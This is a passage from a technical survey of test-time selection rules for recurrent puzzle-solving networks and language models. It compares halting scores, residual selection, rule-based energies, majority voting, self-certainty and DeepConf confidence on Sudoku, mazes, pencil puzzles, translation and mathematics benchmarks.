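Because s estimates the probability that an answer is right, it can also be used to decide when to stop running the model. Sghaier and colleagues ran candidates one at a time on the Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set and stopped as soon as s exceeded 0.9. They reached 94.9% accuracy with an average of 76 supervision steps per puzzle, instead of the 1,600 needed for 100 full runs. Starting 50 runs at once and stopping at the first confident one lowered accuracy to 92.3%, because with 50 runs there was a greater chance that at least one would be confident and wrong early on.

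Illouz also uses the halting score, q, to decide which puzzles need more attempts. The method accepts the first answer if q is at least zero. Otherwise it restarts the network with random values in the answer state, up to 64 times, until q reaches zero. If that never happens, it returns the answer with the highest q.

Illouz tested this on newly trained TRMs. The standard run failed on 141 of 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The halting score rejected 140 of these wrong grids and none of the 859 correct ones. Restarts then raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4%, using the equivalent of about two standard runs per puzzle on average. PTRM reached 98.6% with the same trained network, using the equivalent of 400 standard runs.

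The choice of state to randomize also contributed to this result. Random answer states produced correct grids more often than PTRM's noise in the reasoning state, which reached 97.9% with the same rule for accepting answers and the same limit of 64 restarts.

Unlike AKOrN's energy, the halting score can have a fixed cutoff, because training gives it the same meaning on every puzzle. On 308 puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, 12 of the 96 wrong answers still passed the cutoff. The method never retries those 12 puzzles, so accuracy on the 308 could not exceed 96.1% with any number of restarts. With 64 restarts, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 85.6%.

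## Equilibrium Reasoners: choosing the run that settled best

The halting score ranks answers well because it is trained to identify correct ones. Recurrent networks also have a score that needs no such training. This score, the residual, measures how much the network's internal state would change in one more step. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang and colleagues restart a network many times and keep the run with the smallest residual. Their network has the same design as TRM but is trained differently, and how well this rule works depends heavily on that training.

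### What a small residual guarantees

The score of a run is its mean residual over the last three steps:

score = (1/3) · Σ ‖f(z_t, x) − z_t‖, summed over the last three steps t

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which has tens of thousands of coordinates in the Sudoku network. Averaging over three steps makes it less likely that a run wins because its state happened to change very little in one step. The rule uses neither the digits in the grid nor their probabilities.

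Huang and colleagues work out when a small residual guarantees a correct answer. Suppose that z\* is a *fixed point*, a state that another step leaves unchanged. Suppose also that near z\*, each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L, where L is below 1. If r is the residual at a nearby state z, then

‖z − z\*‖ ≤ ‖z − f(z, x)‖ + ‖f(z, x) − f(z\*, x)‖ ≤ r + L · ‖z − z\*‖

so z is at most r/(1 − L) away from z\*. Now suppose that z\* decodes to the correct grid. Let γ be the smallest lead, over all cells, of the correct digit's raw score over its best rival. If moving the state by a distance d changes no lead by more than G · d, the grid at z is correct whenever

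r < (1 − L) · γ / G

With L = 0.9, γ = 2 and G = 4, any residual below 0.05 is small enough.

If z\* decodes to a wrong grid, then by the same argument the answer is guaranteed to be wrong. A small residual shows only that a run has settled, not that its answer is correct.

When runs settle at different fixed points, residual selection tends to favour the one where they settle fastest. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the residual by roughly L. Over 64 steps, the residual falls to about a thousandth of its starting value if L is 0.9, and to less than a millionth if L is 0.8. Residual selection would therefore choose the fixed point with L = 0.8 even if only the one with L = 0.9 were correct.

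### Four cases

Huang and colleagues use *attractor* for any stable long-run outcome, whether a fixed point or a small region where the state keeps moving. They ran a network from 512 random starting states on Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and distinguished four cases. The table gives their predictions for more steps and more restarts. The last two columns follow from how the selection rules work.

| Attractors | More steps | More restarts | Majority voting | Smallest residual |
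|---|---|---|---|---|
| none correct | no help | no help | wrong | wrong |
| correct and spurious | help only runs already drawn to the correct one | help to reach the correct one | picks the answer that attracts the most runs | picks the answer where runs settle fastest |
| correct but narrow | help runs that are only weakly drawn to it | help to reach it | right if the other runs disagree enough | right once a run settles there |
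| correct and broad | help runs to settle | add little | right | right |

Residual selection most clearly beats majority voting when the correct attractor is narrow and the other runs don't settle. If 2% of starting states lead to it, 128 restarts have a 92% chance of reaching it at least once, and on average two or three runs end there. Residual selection can pick the correct grid if just one run settles on it, while voting picks it only if no wrong grid turns up more often.

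### Training from many starting states

The idea of training a network to reach the same result from any starting state comes from Anil, Pokle and colleagues' *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). They call a network *path independent* if its long-run behaviour on a problem doesn't depend on where it starts. To measure this, they ran a network on a problem, ran it again on the same problem from the final state of a different one, and compared the directions of the two results.

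Path-independent networks did better on problems larger than those in training, such as bigger mazes, when given more steps. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks to compute running totals of bits. Starting half of the training examples from random states made the networks more path independent and more accurate. Penalizing agreement between different starts reduced both path independence and accuracy.

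Anil and colleagues also found that agreement between starts could indicate whether an individual answer was correct, without an answer key. Networks did not need a small residual to be accurate. On mazes of the size used in training, one network had a residual of 11.83 and another 1.4, but they solved 99.96% and 99.99% of the mazes, respectively. Another network never settled at a fixed point and was still right 99.98% of the time. Agreement between starts is therefore closer to a vote among restarts than to choosing the answer with the smallest residual.

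Huang and colleagues made two changes to TRM's training. They drew a new random starting state for each training run instead of always using the same one, and they added noise to every step:

z ← z + (1 − λ) · (f(z, x) − z) + βε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, β = 0.01 sets its size, and λ = 0.05 makes each step slightly shorter. The network runs on the same puzzle from many random starting states, and training penalizes it whenever one of them leads to a wrong answer. The noise is meant to push runs out of weak spurious attractors.

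The table shows exact accuracy in percent. The last row uses residual selection.

| Network | Steps | Restarts | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 16 | 1 | 84.8 | 44.9 |
| with random starts | 16 | 1 | 86.0 | 68.6 |
| with random starts and noise | 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| same network | 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| same network | 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

On mazes, the new training raised single-run accuracy by 37 points. The gain on Sudoku was under two points, but it persisted when the researchers trained five networks with each method, averaging 84.3% without the new training and 86.2% with it. Accuracy also depended less on the starting state. The researchers' measure of this dependence, where zero means none, fell from 28.6% to 1.3% on mazes and from 3.6% to 0.1% on Sudoku.

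Restarts helped only when each run had at least about four steps. With fewer steps, the runs had not come close enough to an attractor for comparing them to be useful.

### Residual selection against the vote

Huang and colleagues plotted the Sudoku accuracy of residual selection and majority voting against the number of restarts for three networks: the original TRM, TRM with random starts, and TRM with random starts and noise. On the original TRM, residual selection can do worse than majority voting, which they attribute to runs settling in spurious attractors. With random starts, and especially with added noise, residual selection matches or beats majority voting at the same number of restarts and levels off at a higher accuracy.

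The original TRM may also be at a disadvantage because it was trained from one fixed starting state. Random restarts put it in states that didn't occur in training, where a small residual may not reliably indicate a correct answer. The plot therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing spurious attractors and how much comes from training the network under the same conditions as the test.

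Huang and colleagues' code release includes more exact figures for the fully trained Sudoku network, run with 64 steps and 128 restarts. The second row is an average over five repeats.

| Test puzzles | Majority voting | Smallest residual | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of Sudoku-Extreme | 99.60% | 99.79% | 99.80% |
| sample of 2,048 | 98.67% | 99.19% | 99.20% |

On the full test set, majority voting gets about 1,700 puzzles wrong and residual selection about 890. Residual selection picks a correct grid almost every time one of the runs produces one. But most of the gain over a single run comes from the restarts, which raise accuracy from 93.0% to 99.6% with majority voting. Residual selection adds only 0.2 points more.

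The advantage also seems to depend on keeping just one run. The published results include a second accuracy based on residuals, 99.56% on the full set and 98.60% on the sample, both slightly below the accuracy of majority voting. This second accuracy probably comes from combining the four most settled runs, since the settings select four.

For mazes, the paper reports 93.0% accuracy with residual selection but doesn't report the accuracy of majority voting on the same runs. The rise from 88.9% therefore reflects the combined effect of restarts and selection, and doesn't show that residual selection beats voting.

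Equilibrium Reasoners describes the residual as a learned proxy for correctness, whose reliability depends on the attractors that training produces. Results from training on the original Maze-Hard data support this. More steps left accuracy flat or slightly lower, and random starts and noise became counterproductive. A run can settle well on a shortest path other than the recorded one.

### Stable wrong answers

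Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied how spurious attractors arise in HRM, TRM's larger predecessor. They tracked HRM's internal state on individual Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and found two kinds of failure. In one, the state wanders or oscillates without settling. In the other, it converges to a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid. Residual selection could reject the first kind but not the second.

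Some successful runs also spent many steps near a wrong fixed point before suddenly jumping to the correct one. For one such puzzle, Ren and Liu started the network from many states on a plane through its internal space. It generally moved towards whichever of the two fixed points was closer. It found the solution in one or two steps when it started near the correct one, but when it started near the wrong one, it stayed there for a long and variable number of steps, or permanently.

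Ren and Liu counted how often digits repeat in a grid's rows, columns and boxes to find out what makes a wrong grid stable. A valid grid has a count of zero. On the way from the wrong fixed point to the correct one, the count rose slightly and then dropped to zero, so the wrong grid was a shallow local minimum of this count. This fits a network that reduces rule violations and gets stuck where any small change would add more. But it is one example, and they caution that it doesn't prove HRM minimizes this count.

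They also found the opposite problem, correct answers that are not stable. When they gave HRM very easy puzzles, with only one row or even one cell blank, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time. Residual selection could wrongly reject a run that had reached a correct grid but was not staying there. Adding easier versions of the puzzles to the training data fixed the instability and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

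Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the network, instead of the starting state, to escape wrong fixed points. They relabelled the digits to make nine equivalent puzzles and used ten versions of the network saved during training. A majority vote among the runs that halted in time, together with the easier training puzzles, raised accuracy to 96.9%. The vote can still succeed when some runs settle on wrong answers, because relabelling can lead the network to different wrong grids, while every correct run gives the same one.

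On Maze-Hard, wrong fixed points were rarer, and most failures came from answers that didn't stay stable.

### Wrong answers that look settled for a while

A run can also have a small residual without having reached an attractor. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied how long recurrent networks, including Equilibrium Reasoners, take to settle. For each puzzle, they ran the network from 40,000 points on a random two-dimensional slice through the space of starting states and counted the steps until the decoded answer stopped changing.

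On hard puzzles, the maps of settling times were fractal, with new detail appearing at each magnification. Two almost identical starting states could take very different times to settle. Puzzles that needed more steps had more variation, on average, within small patches of their maps.

These maps show settling time, not correctness. They exclude slices where fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the network's final answer, which removes many of the cases with competing attractors. The remaining slices show that restarts can help even when nearly all runs would eventually agree, because only some starting states settle within a limited number of steps, and residual selection favours those.

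The delays come from *saddle points*, states that attract the network along some directions and repel it along others. Near them, the networks' answers were almost correct, such as Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits or maze paths that ran into dead ends. Lai and colleagues also watched saddle points form while a small network learned to solve systems of equations. Early in training, most of its attractors were wrong solutions. After about 150,000 training steps, these attractors lost their stability and became saddle points, and the network began to reach the correct solution.

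Saddle points pose a risk for residual selection, which Lai and colleagues didn't test. A saddle point is a fixed point, so the residual is close to zero near it. Suppose a run starts 0.0001 from a saddle point and each step multiplies that distance by 1.2. Its residual is 0.2 times the distance and stays below 0.001 for 21 steps. Averaging the residual over the last three steps cannot distinguish this run from one that has settled for good. Running all the candidates for longer gives such runs time to leave the saddle point.

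### Correct answers that never settle

*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) tested how well settling separates right from wrong answers in the released Equilibrium Reasoners. The Sudoku network ran for 1,024 steps and the maze network for 512. A run counted as settled if the relative change in its state stayed below 0.05 throughout the last 64 steps.

On Sudoku, 95.9% of runs settled, and all of these gave the correct grid throughout those 64 steps. Of the runs that didn't settle, 96.4% kept changing their answers. On mazes, 85.3% of runs settled, and 98.5% of these were correct. The other 1.5% settled on a wrong path, so their mistakes could not be detected from a small residual. Spurious fixed points are therefore rare in these networks, which helps explain why residual selection works so well on Sudoku.

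This link between settling and correctness almost disappeared under a different training method. Inui and colleagues trained similar networks on the average of their outputs over many steps, instead of the last output, and took answers from the same average. In a version with a slightly smaller internal state, about half of the runs never settled, though this share varied widely between trained networks. On average, 97.9% of the unsettled Sudoku runs still gave a stable, correct answer, compared with 99.7% of the settled ones. For mazes, the figures were 97.5% and 100.0%. With the usual training, fewer runs of this smaller version failed to settle, but about 88% of those that did kept changing their answers. Whether a large residual signals a wrong answer therefore depends on the training method.

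## Several selection rules on the same puzzle answers

Zhao and Tang's comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule, because every rule chooses from the same 128 candidates per puzzle. They also add their own energy, which they compute from the puzzle's rules.

### The shared candidates

The candidates come from Equilibrium Reasoners, with 64 steps per run. Zhao and Tang used the 2,048 puzzles of Sudoku-Lite, 301 puzzles of five types from Pencil Puzzle Bench, and the 1,000 test mazes of Maze-Unique. The table gives exact accuracy in percent.

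| Rule | Sudoku | Pencil Puzzle Bench | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| single run | 89.31 | 68.44 | 89.10 |
| majority voting | 97.90 | 79.07 | 97.80 |
| highest halting score | 98.54 | 83.39 | 97.30 |
| highest confidence | 98.58 | 80.73 | 97.80 |
| lowest rule-based energy | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |
| oracle | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |

On Sudoku, the choice of rule hardly matters. Compared with a single run, majority voting solves 176 more puzzles, and a perfect rule would solve 195 more. Choosing by confidence solves 14 more than majority voting and one more than choosing by the halting score.

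On mazes, choosing by majority vote or by confidence solves 978, and choosing by the halting score solves 973. Sghaier and colleagues also found the halting score weaker than the vote on mazes. Each maze has a single correct path, so ambiguous answers can't explain the halting score's weaker result.

The vote does worst on Pencil Puzzle Bench. A correct candidate exists for 265 of the 301 puzzles, and the vote misses 27 of them, compared with 22 for confidence and 14 for the halting score. On N-Queens, the vote failed partly because correct runs were divided among several valid answers. That can't happen here because *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) includes only puzzles with a verified unique solution. On these 27 puzzles, the network produced a particular wrong answer at least as often as the right one.

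Choosing by confidence gets only five more puzzles right than majority voting on this set, which could easily be chance. The halting score's lead of 13 is more convincing, but the published totals don't show how many puzzles each rule got right that the other got wrong.

Zhao and Tang didn't test choosing the answer with the smallest residual. Huang and colleagues did, and got 93.0% on Maze-Unique with the same number of steps and restarts. Single runs were about equally accurate in both experiments, so the candidate answers were probably similar. If so, majority voting beats residual selection by nearly five points on mazes but is slightly worse on Sudoku.

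### Better single runs, worse selection

Zhao and Tang repeated the maze test with 16 steps per run instead of 64.

| Rule | 16 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| single run | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| highest halting score | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| highest confidence | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| oracle | 99.9 | 99.3 |

Longer runs are individually more accurate, but choosing among them gives worse results. Part of the loss occurs because fewer mazes have a correct candidate, 993 at 64 steps compared with 999 at 16. Most of it comes from selection, since the halting score failed to pick a correct candidate for five of these mazes at 16 steps and 20 at 64.

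Zhao and Tang observed that both scores quickly level off as a run gets longer, which may leave too little difference between the scores of right and wrong paths. The networks also trained on runs of at most 16 steps, so the scores may be less reliable on longer runs.

### An energy made from the rules

Zhao and Tang borrow the form of their energy from *Hopfield networks*, models of memory whose energy is low when the current state resembles a stored pattern. Here the stored patterns are the legal ways to fill a small part of the puzzle. In Sudoku, each row, column and box has its own set of patterns, which contain every digit once and agree with the given digits. The energy of a candidate is

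E = −Σ_j τ · ln Σ_m exp( (1/τ) · Σ_i L(i, m_i) )

The outer sum is over the 27 units j (rows, columns and boxes), and the next sum is over the legal patterns m for each unit. L(i, m_i) is the log of the probability the run assigns to the pattern's digit in cell i. The temperature τ sets how strongly the best-matching pattern dominates. At τ = 1, the sum over patterns is the probability that the unit would be legal if each cell's digit were drawn independently from the run's probabilities.

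For example, suppose a row has seven given digits and lacks only 3 and 8. It has two legal patterns, 3 then 8 and 8 then 3. Two runs give these probabilities:

| Run | First blank | Second blank | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for 3, 0.10 for 8 | 0.20 for 3, 0.80 for 8 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.90 for 3, 0.10 for 8 | 0.95 for 3, 0.05 for 8 | 0.925 |

At τ = 1, the row's contribution to the energy is

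- −ln(0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20) = −ln 0.74 = 0.30 for run A
- −ln(0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = −ln 0.14 = 1.97 for run B

Run B has higher confidence, but it has 3 in both cells. Selecting by confidence would give run B on this row, while selecting by energy gives run A.

A row with nine blanks has 362,880 legal patterns. Zhao and Tang's program computes the exact sum without listing them, by building up totals from smaller parts of the row.

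The other puzzles use a distance instead of probabilities. In Light Up, where the solver places lamps on a grid, a numbered clue gives the number of neighbouring cells that hold a lamp. The distance is the share of those cells in which the candidate differs from a legal pattern, and Zhao and Tang multiply it by 128. At a low temperature, if one of a clue's four neighbouring cells is wrong, the clue therefore adds about 32 to the energy.

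Some rules apply to the whole grid and can't be broken down into small patterns. In a maze, every cell on the path should have two neighbours on the path, except the start and the goal, which should have one. A closed loop elsewhere in the maze also satisfies this rule, so a separate penalty applies if the path doesn't connect the start and goal or if it contains a loop. Similar penalties cover connectivity in the Pencil Puzzle Bench puzzles.

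### Checking rules is not self-assessment

On mazes and on the Pencil Puzzle Bench puzzles other than Sudoku, this energy uses only the finished answer and the rules, so it is a handwritten verifier. On Sudoku, it combines the rules with the network's own probabilities.

Every puzzle in the three sets has exactly one solution, so a program that rejects rule-breaking answers would find the correct candidate whenever there is one. It would match the oracle in all three columns, and on any other set of candidates for these puzzles, without computing an energy. The Sudoku energy doesn't guarantee this, because a legal grid predicted with low confidence can have a higher energy than a grid predicted with high confidence that has one low-confidence violation. On these candidates, though, the energy never selected a wrong answer when a correct one was available.

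The match with the oracle thus shows that checking a solution against the rules works, as expected for Sudoku, but not that the network's own scores can identify correct answers. The rows for the halting score and confidence are the evidence on that. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, selecting by the halting score still finds 14 fewer solved puzzles than checking the rules does.

Zhao and Tang acknowledge much of this in discussing their limitations, where they write that their comparisons don't separate the energy's local terms from "a discrete rule checker or global penalties". They also note that a task with unknown rules would first need a way to infer them.

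Zhao and Tang's headline result for Sudoku, 98.97%, is slightly above the table's 98.83% because it comes from different candidates, generated with *parallel tempering*, which runs the network at several temperatures and swaps states between them depending on the states' energies. They haven't tested whether this gain of three solved puzzles holds with other random seeds.

A program that knows the rules can also use the network's digit probabilities to build new answers. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested a version of TRM that failed on 469 of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, and every wrong grid broke a rule. A search program then tried the network's four most probable digits in each blank cell and kept only legal combinations. This raised the number of solved puzzles from 531 to 754, although the researchers chose the limit of four using the same puzzles. If the search can try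 all nine digits, it no longer needs the network.

### A vote that failed where internal scores succeeded

An appendix to Zhao and Tang's paper comes closer to testing self-assessment. They built a version of the Equilibrium Reasoner around the Energy Transformer, whose updates lower an energy computed from the network's internal state. Unlike the rule-based energy, this one contains no Sudoku rules. Each selection rule chose among 16 candidate answers for each puzzle in Sudoku-Lite.

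| Rule | Puzzles solved | Exact accuracy | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| single run | 1,351 | 65.97% | 87.79% |
| majority voting | 1,337 | 65.28% | 88.13% |
| highest confidence | 1,574 | 76.86% | 91.25% |
| lowest built-in energy | 1,574 | 76.86% | 91.20% |

Majority voting was no better than a single run, while choosing by either of the two internal scores gained almost 11 points. On at least 237 puzzles, choosing by energy gave a correct grid when majority voting did not.

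The vote could have missed these grids in two ways. Several runs may have ended in the same wrong grid, or the correct grid may have appeared once among 16 different grids and lost the tie-break.

Choosing by energy and choosing by confidence solved the same number of puzzles, but they didn't always pick the same grids, since their shares of correct cells differ slightly. Building an energy into the network therefore brought no advantage over using its confidence. It also seems to have made the network worse, because even the network's best result is far below the 89.31% that the ordinary Equilibrium Reasoner reaches in a single run. Internal scores did beat the vote in this test, but on a weak network that few people would choose for Sudoku.

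### Sampling until an answer passes a check

A solver with a reliable check can keep trying until an answer passes, instead of fixing the number of candidates in advance. Waugh gave language models a program that checks each position against the puzzle's rules. On the benchmark's 300 puzzles, this raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.3% to 30.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting from 20.2% to 56.0%. The models could also use the checks to correct mistakes as they worked, so the gain isn't only from rejecting bad answers.

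If a solver has no rules for checking answers, it has to rely on the network's own scores. Corbett and colleagues tried stopping as soon as any run had a high enough halting score. On Sudoku, this gave nearly the same accuracy with about a seventh of the steps. On Maze-Hard, the search stopped after three steps and accuracy fell by about two points. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports accuracy separately with a certificate, which is proof that an answer is valid, and with the model's own halting score.

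The most accurate self-checking solver on Sudoku is the one that Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, describe. For each cell, it keeps a list of the digits that are still possible. A step works as follows:

- The network gives every remaining digit a probability, and the solver removes those below about 0.1.
- If a cell has no digits left, or a separate output of the network signals a conflict, the solver abandons this attempt.
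- If every cell has exactly one digit left and there is no conflict, the solver returns the grid.
- Otherwise it picks an undecided cell at random, fixes it to the most probable digit and continues.

Many attempts run in parallel, and the first to finish supplies the answer. If none finishes within 1,000 rounds, the solver abstains. The procedure doesn't check the rows, columns or boxes, so whether it accepts an answer depends on what the network has learned.

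On the full Sudoku-Extreme test set, the solver found the solution to 99.988% of puzzles on average. Three separately trained networks gave four wrong answers in 1.27 million puzzle attempts and abstained on the other attempts they failed. A larger budget made wrong answers more common, as it does with rare traps. Increasing the budget from one round to 10,000 cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 75% to 0.0025% but raised wrong answers from about one to ten per million.

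Davis and colleagues also tried majority voting among 15 separately trained networks instead of runs of one network. This vote solved all 422,786 test puzzles. Two or more networks agreed on a wrong grid for only three puzzles. Runs of a single network are more likely to repeat a mistake because they share the same weights.

The learned check was much less reliable elsewhere. On Maze-Hard, networks trained with one recorded path per maze failed 30 times in 3,000 attempts, and 27 of the failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Most were paths slightly longer than the shortest one. Davis and colleagues also trained a solver on a Sudoku variant with four to six joined hexagons and tested it on puzzles with seven to ten. It solved 77.2% and gave wrong answers to 15.8%. These puzzles have unique solutions too, so a program that checked the rules would have rejected every wrong grid.

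## Language models: likelihood and confidence against the vote

A language model computes the likelihood of each answer while generating it, and the simplest way to use these likelihoods is to keep the most probable answer. Researchers in machine translation tried this before today's reasoning models existed, and it failed badly.

### The most probable translation

Translation systems usually look for a probable translation with *beam search*, which builds the output word by word and keeps only the most probable beginnings, often ten, at each step, so it can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find it. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their search could safely drop any beginning that was already less probable than some complete translation.

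A neural network translated 2,169 sentences from English to German, and for 51.8% of them its most probable output was an empty translation. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with beam search and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and its output was usable largely because of these failures. Three other networks, including a highly optimized one, gave the empty translation the highest probability for 26% to 48% of sentences.

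### Length bias

The cause is a bias towards short outputs. The probability of a translation is the product of its words' probabilities, so it shrinks with every word. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, including the end marker, and each has a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty translation contains only the end marker. If the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the start of the sentence, the empty translation is more probable than the good one.

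| Output | Words | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty translation | 1 | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| good translation | 20 | −7.13 | −0.36 |
| good translation with ten repeated words | 30 | −7.65 | −0.25 |

The empty translation has the highest log-likelihood. If the good translation had only ten words, its log-likelihood would be −3.57, the highest by a wide margin. Stahlberg and Byrne also found that an empty translation scored best for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

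*Length normalization* divides the log-likelihood by the number of words, which puts the good translation far ahead of the empty one. But it can favor translations that are too long. In the last row of the table, the translation goes on to repeat itself, and each repeated word has a probability of 0.95 because repetition is easy to predict. These words raise the average, so the padded translation has the best score.

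Stahlberg and Byrne also ran exact search with length normalization, on the 48% of sentences for which the search finished in time. Normalization corrected the length of the translations and raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary beam search without normalization still scored higher, at 37.0.

### The candidate most similar to the others

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the rule was more at fault than the model. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English. The samples had roughly the right length and vocabulary, while beam search output tended to be too short. Empty translations appeared for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and the test set, and then only about once in 1,000 samples, which makes them an example of the rare traps described earlier.

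A vote over complete translations doesn't work either, because the same sentence can be translated in so many ways. On the hardest test set, all 1,000 samples were different for 87% of sentences. Eikema and Aziz instead used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which chooses the candidate h with the highest average similarity to the S samples:

(1/S) · Σ u(y_s, h), summed over the samples y_s

Here u measures how similar two translations are. An empty translation resembles none of the others, so its average similarity is very low, no matter how probable it is.

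The table gives results with 30 samples, scored by METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation. The German test sentences came from news articles, while the Nepali and Sinhala ones came from a different kind of text than the training data.

| Languages | One random sample | Beam search | Most similar sample | Best sample (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
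| Nepali and Sinhala | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The similarity rule beat beam search for the languages with little training data and lost for German. The similarity rule had an advantage because METEOR was both the similarity u and the final grade. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) shares Eikema and Aziz's view that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but examines why the most probable outputs are bad and whether methods that look for them can still be useful.

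Majority voting is the same rule with a cruder measure of similarity. If u is 1 when two candidates have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, a candidate's average similarity is its answer's share of the votes. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applied majority voting to *chains of thought*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The vote beat a single chain written by always choosing the most probable next word, on every task and with all four language models in the paper. Voting became the standard baseline for researchers testing confidence scores.

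### Self-certainty

Even after length normalization, likelihood is a poor guide to which chain is right. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that it often favoured chains that never reached an answer, for example because the model had started repeating itself. They proposed *self-certainty*, which takes into account the probabilities of all the words the model could have written:

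−(1/(nV)) · Σ_i Σ_j ln( V · p_i(j) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the chain, V is the vocabulary size, and p_i(j) is the probability of token j at position i. The score is zero when all tokens are equally probable and rises as the distribution moves away from uniform.

A vocabulary of four tokens shows how this differs from likelihood:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
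| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.70, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.46 |

The last distribution has the highest self-certainty, although the next token is much less certain than in the row above. Self-certainty depends most on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens, so a chain can score well even when the model splits most of its probability between two reasonable continuations.

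In tests on competition mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, accuracy kept rising up to 64 candidates with self-certainty, but levelled off or fell after 16 with likelihood or entropy. Self-certainty also had little bias toward longer chains of reasoning, unlike the other scores.

### One chain or a ranked vote

Choosing the single most certain chain still loses to the vote. To combine the two, Kang and colleagues rank the N chains by self-certainty and give the chain at rank r

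(N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer. When p is zero, this is ordinary majority voting, and when p is very large, the top-ranked chain decides alone. With five chains and p = 1, the chains cast 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. If the two most certain chains answer 24 and the other three answer 18, then 24 wins by nine votes to six. Unlike the weighted vote described earlier, this one uses only the order of the scores, so their scale doesn't matter.

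The table shows accuracy in percent on two mathematics datasets, a set of school mathematics problems, and a test of predicting a program's output. The first dataset had 32 candidate answers per question, and the others had 64.

| Rule | LiveBench-Math | MATH | GSM8K | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first readable answer | 17.66 | 49.09 | 82.08 | 42.93 |
| most certain chain | 22.01 | 56.70 | 88.90 | 45.83 |
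| majority voting | 26.25 | 63.40 | 90.99 | 50.42 |
| ranked vote, p = 1.2 | 26.69 | 64.10 | 90.95 | 50.85 |

Self-certainty carries information, since choosing the most certain chain beats taking the first one by 3 to 8 points. But majority voting beats the most certain chain by another 2 to 7 points. The ranked vote adds at most 0.7 points to majority voting, and nothing on GSM8K. The best p rose with the number of candidates, from about 0.5 for eight to 1.2 for 64, and Kang and colleagues recommend trying several values to find it.

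Accuracy depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Choosing the answer whose chains have the highest *average* self-certainty got 46.9% on MATH with eight candidates and only 32.9% with 64. Under this rule, an answer given by one very certain chain beats an answer given by forty slightly less certain ones, and adding candidates produces more of these one-off answers. Adding up the self-certainty for each answer got 63.5%, almost the same as the plain vote.

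The pattern was similar for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. On MATH problems of medium difficulty, it got 84.1% when the answer came from the chain with the highest self-certainty out of 64, 87.6% with majority voting and at most 88.1% with a ranked vote. Self-certainty is more useful when there are no matching answers to count, as with computer programs, since two correct programs are rarely identical. On a code-writing test, the program with the highest self-certainty was right more often than one written by always choosing the most probable next token.

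### Confidence in parts of a chain

An average over a whole chain can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore measure confidence locally. Their method, DeepConf, starts from the confidence at each token,

C_i = −(1/k) · Σ ln P_i(j), summed over the k most probable tokens j

Because probabilities add up to one, an almost certain top token leaves little probability for the others. Their logarithms are then strongly negative, so the minus sign makes C_i high.

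DeepConf then averages C_i over overlapping windows, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores a chain by its least confident window, by the average of its least confident 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. Suppose a chain of 20,480 tokens has a confidence of 12 except in one window, where it drops to 6. The average over the whole chain is still 11.4, but the least confident window scores 6. Fu and colleagues observed such drops where the model wrote words like "wait" and "think again".

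Each chain's answer then counts as a vote, weighted by the chain's confidence. A filter can first remove all but the most confident 90% or 10% of chains. The researchers generated 4,096 chains per question with five open reasoning models, mostly on competition mathematics, and repeatedly drew 512 of them. Majority voting averaged 83.0% over 23 combinations of model and test set. The table gives the averages for DeepConf.

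| Confidence measured over | All chains, weighted | Top 90%, weighted | Top 10%, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole chain | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| first 10% of tokens | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |
| least confident window | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
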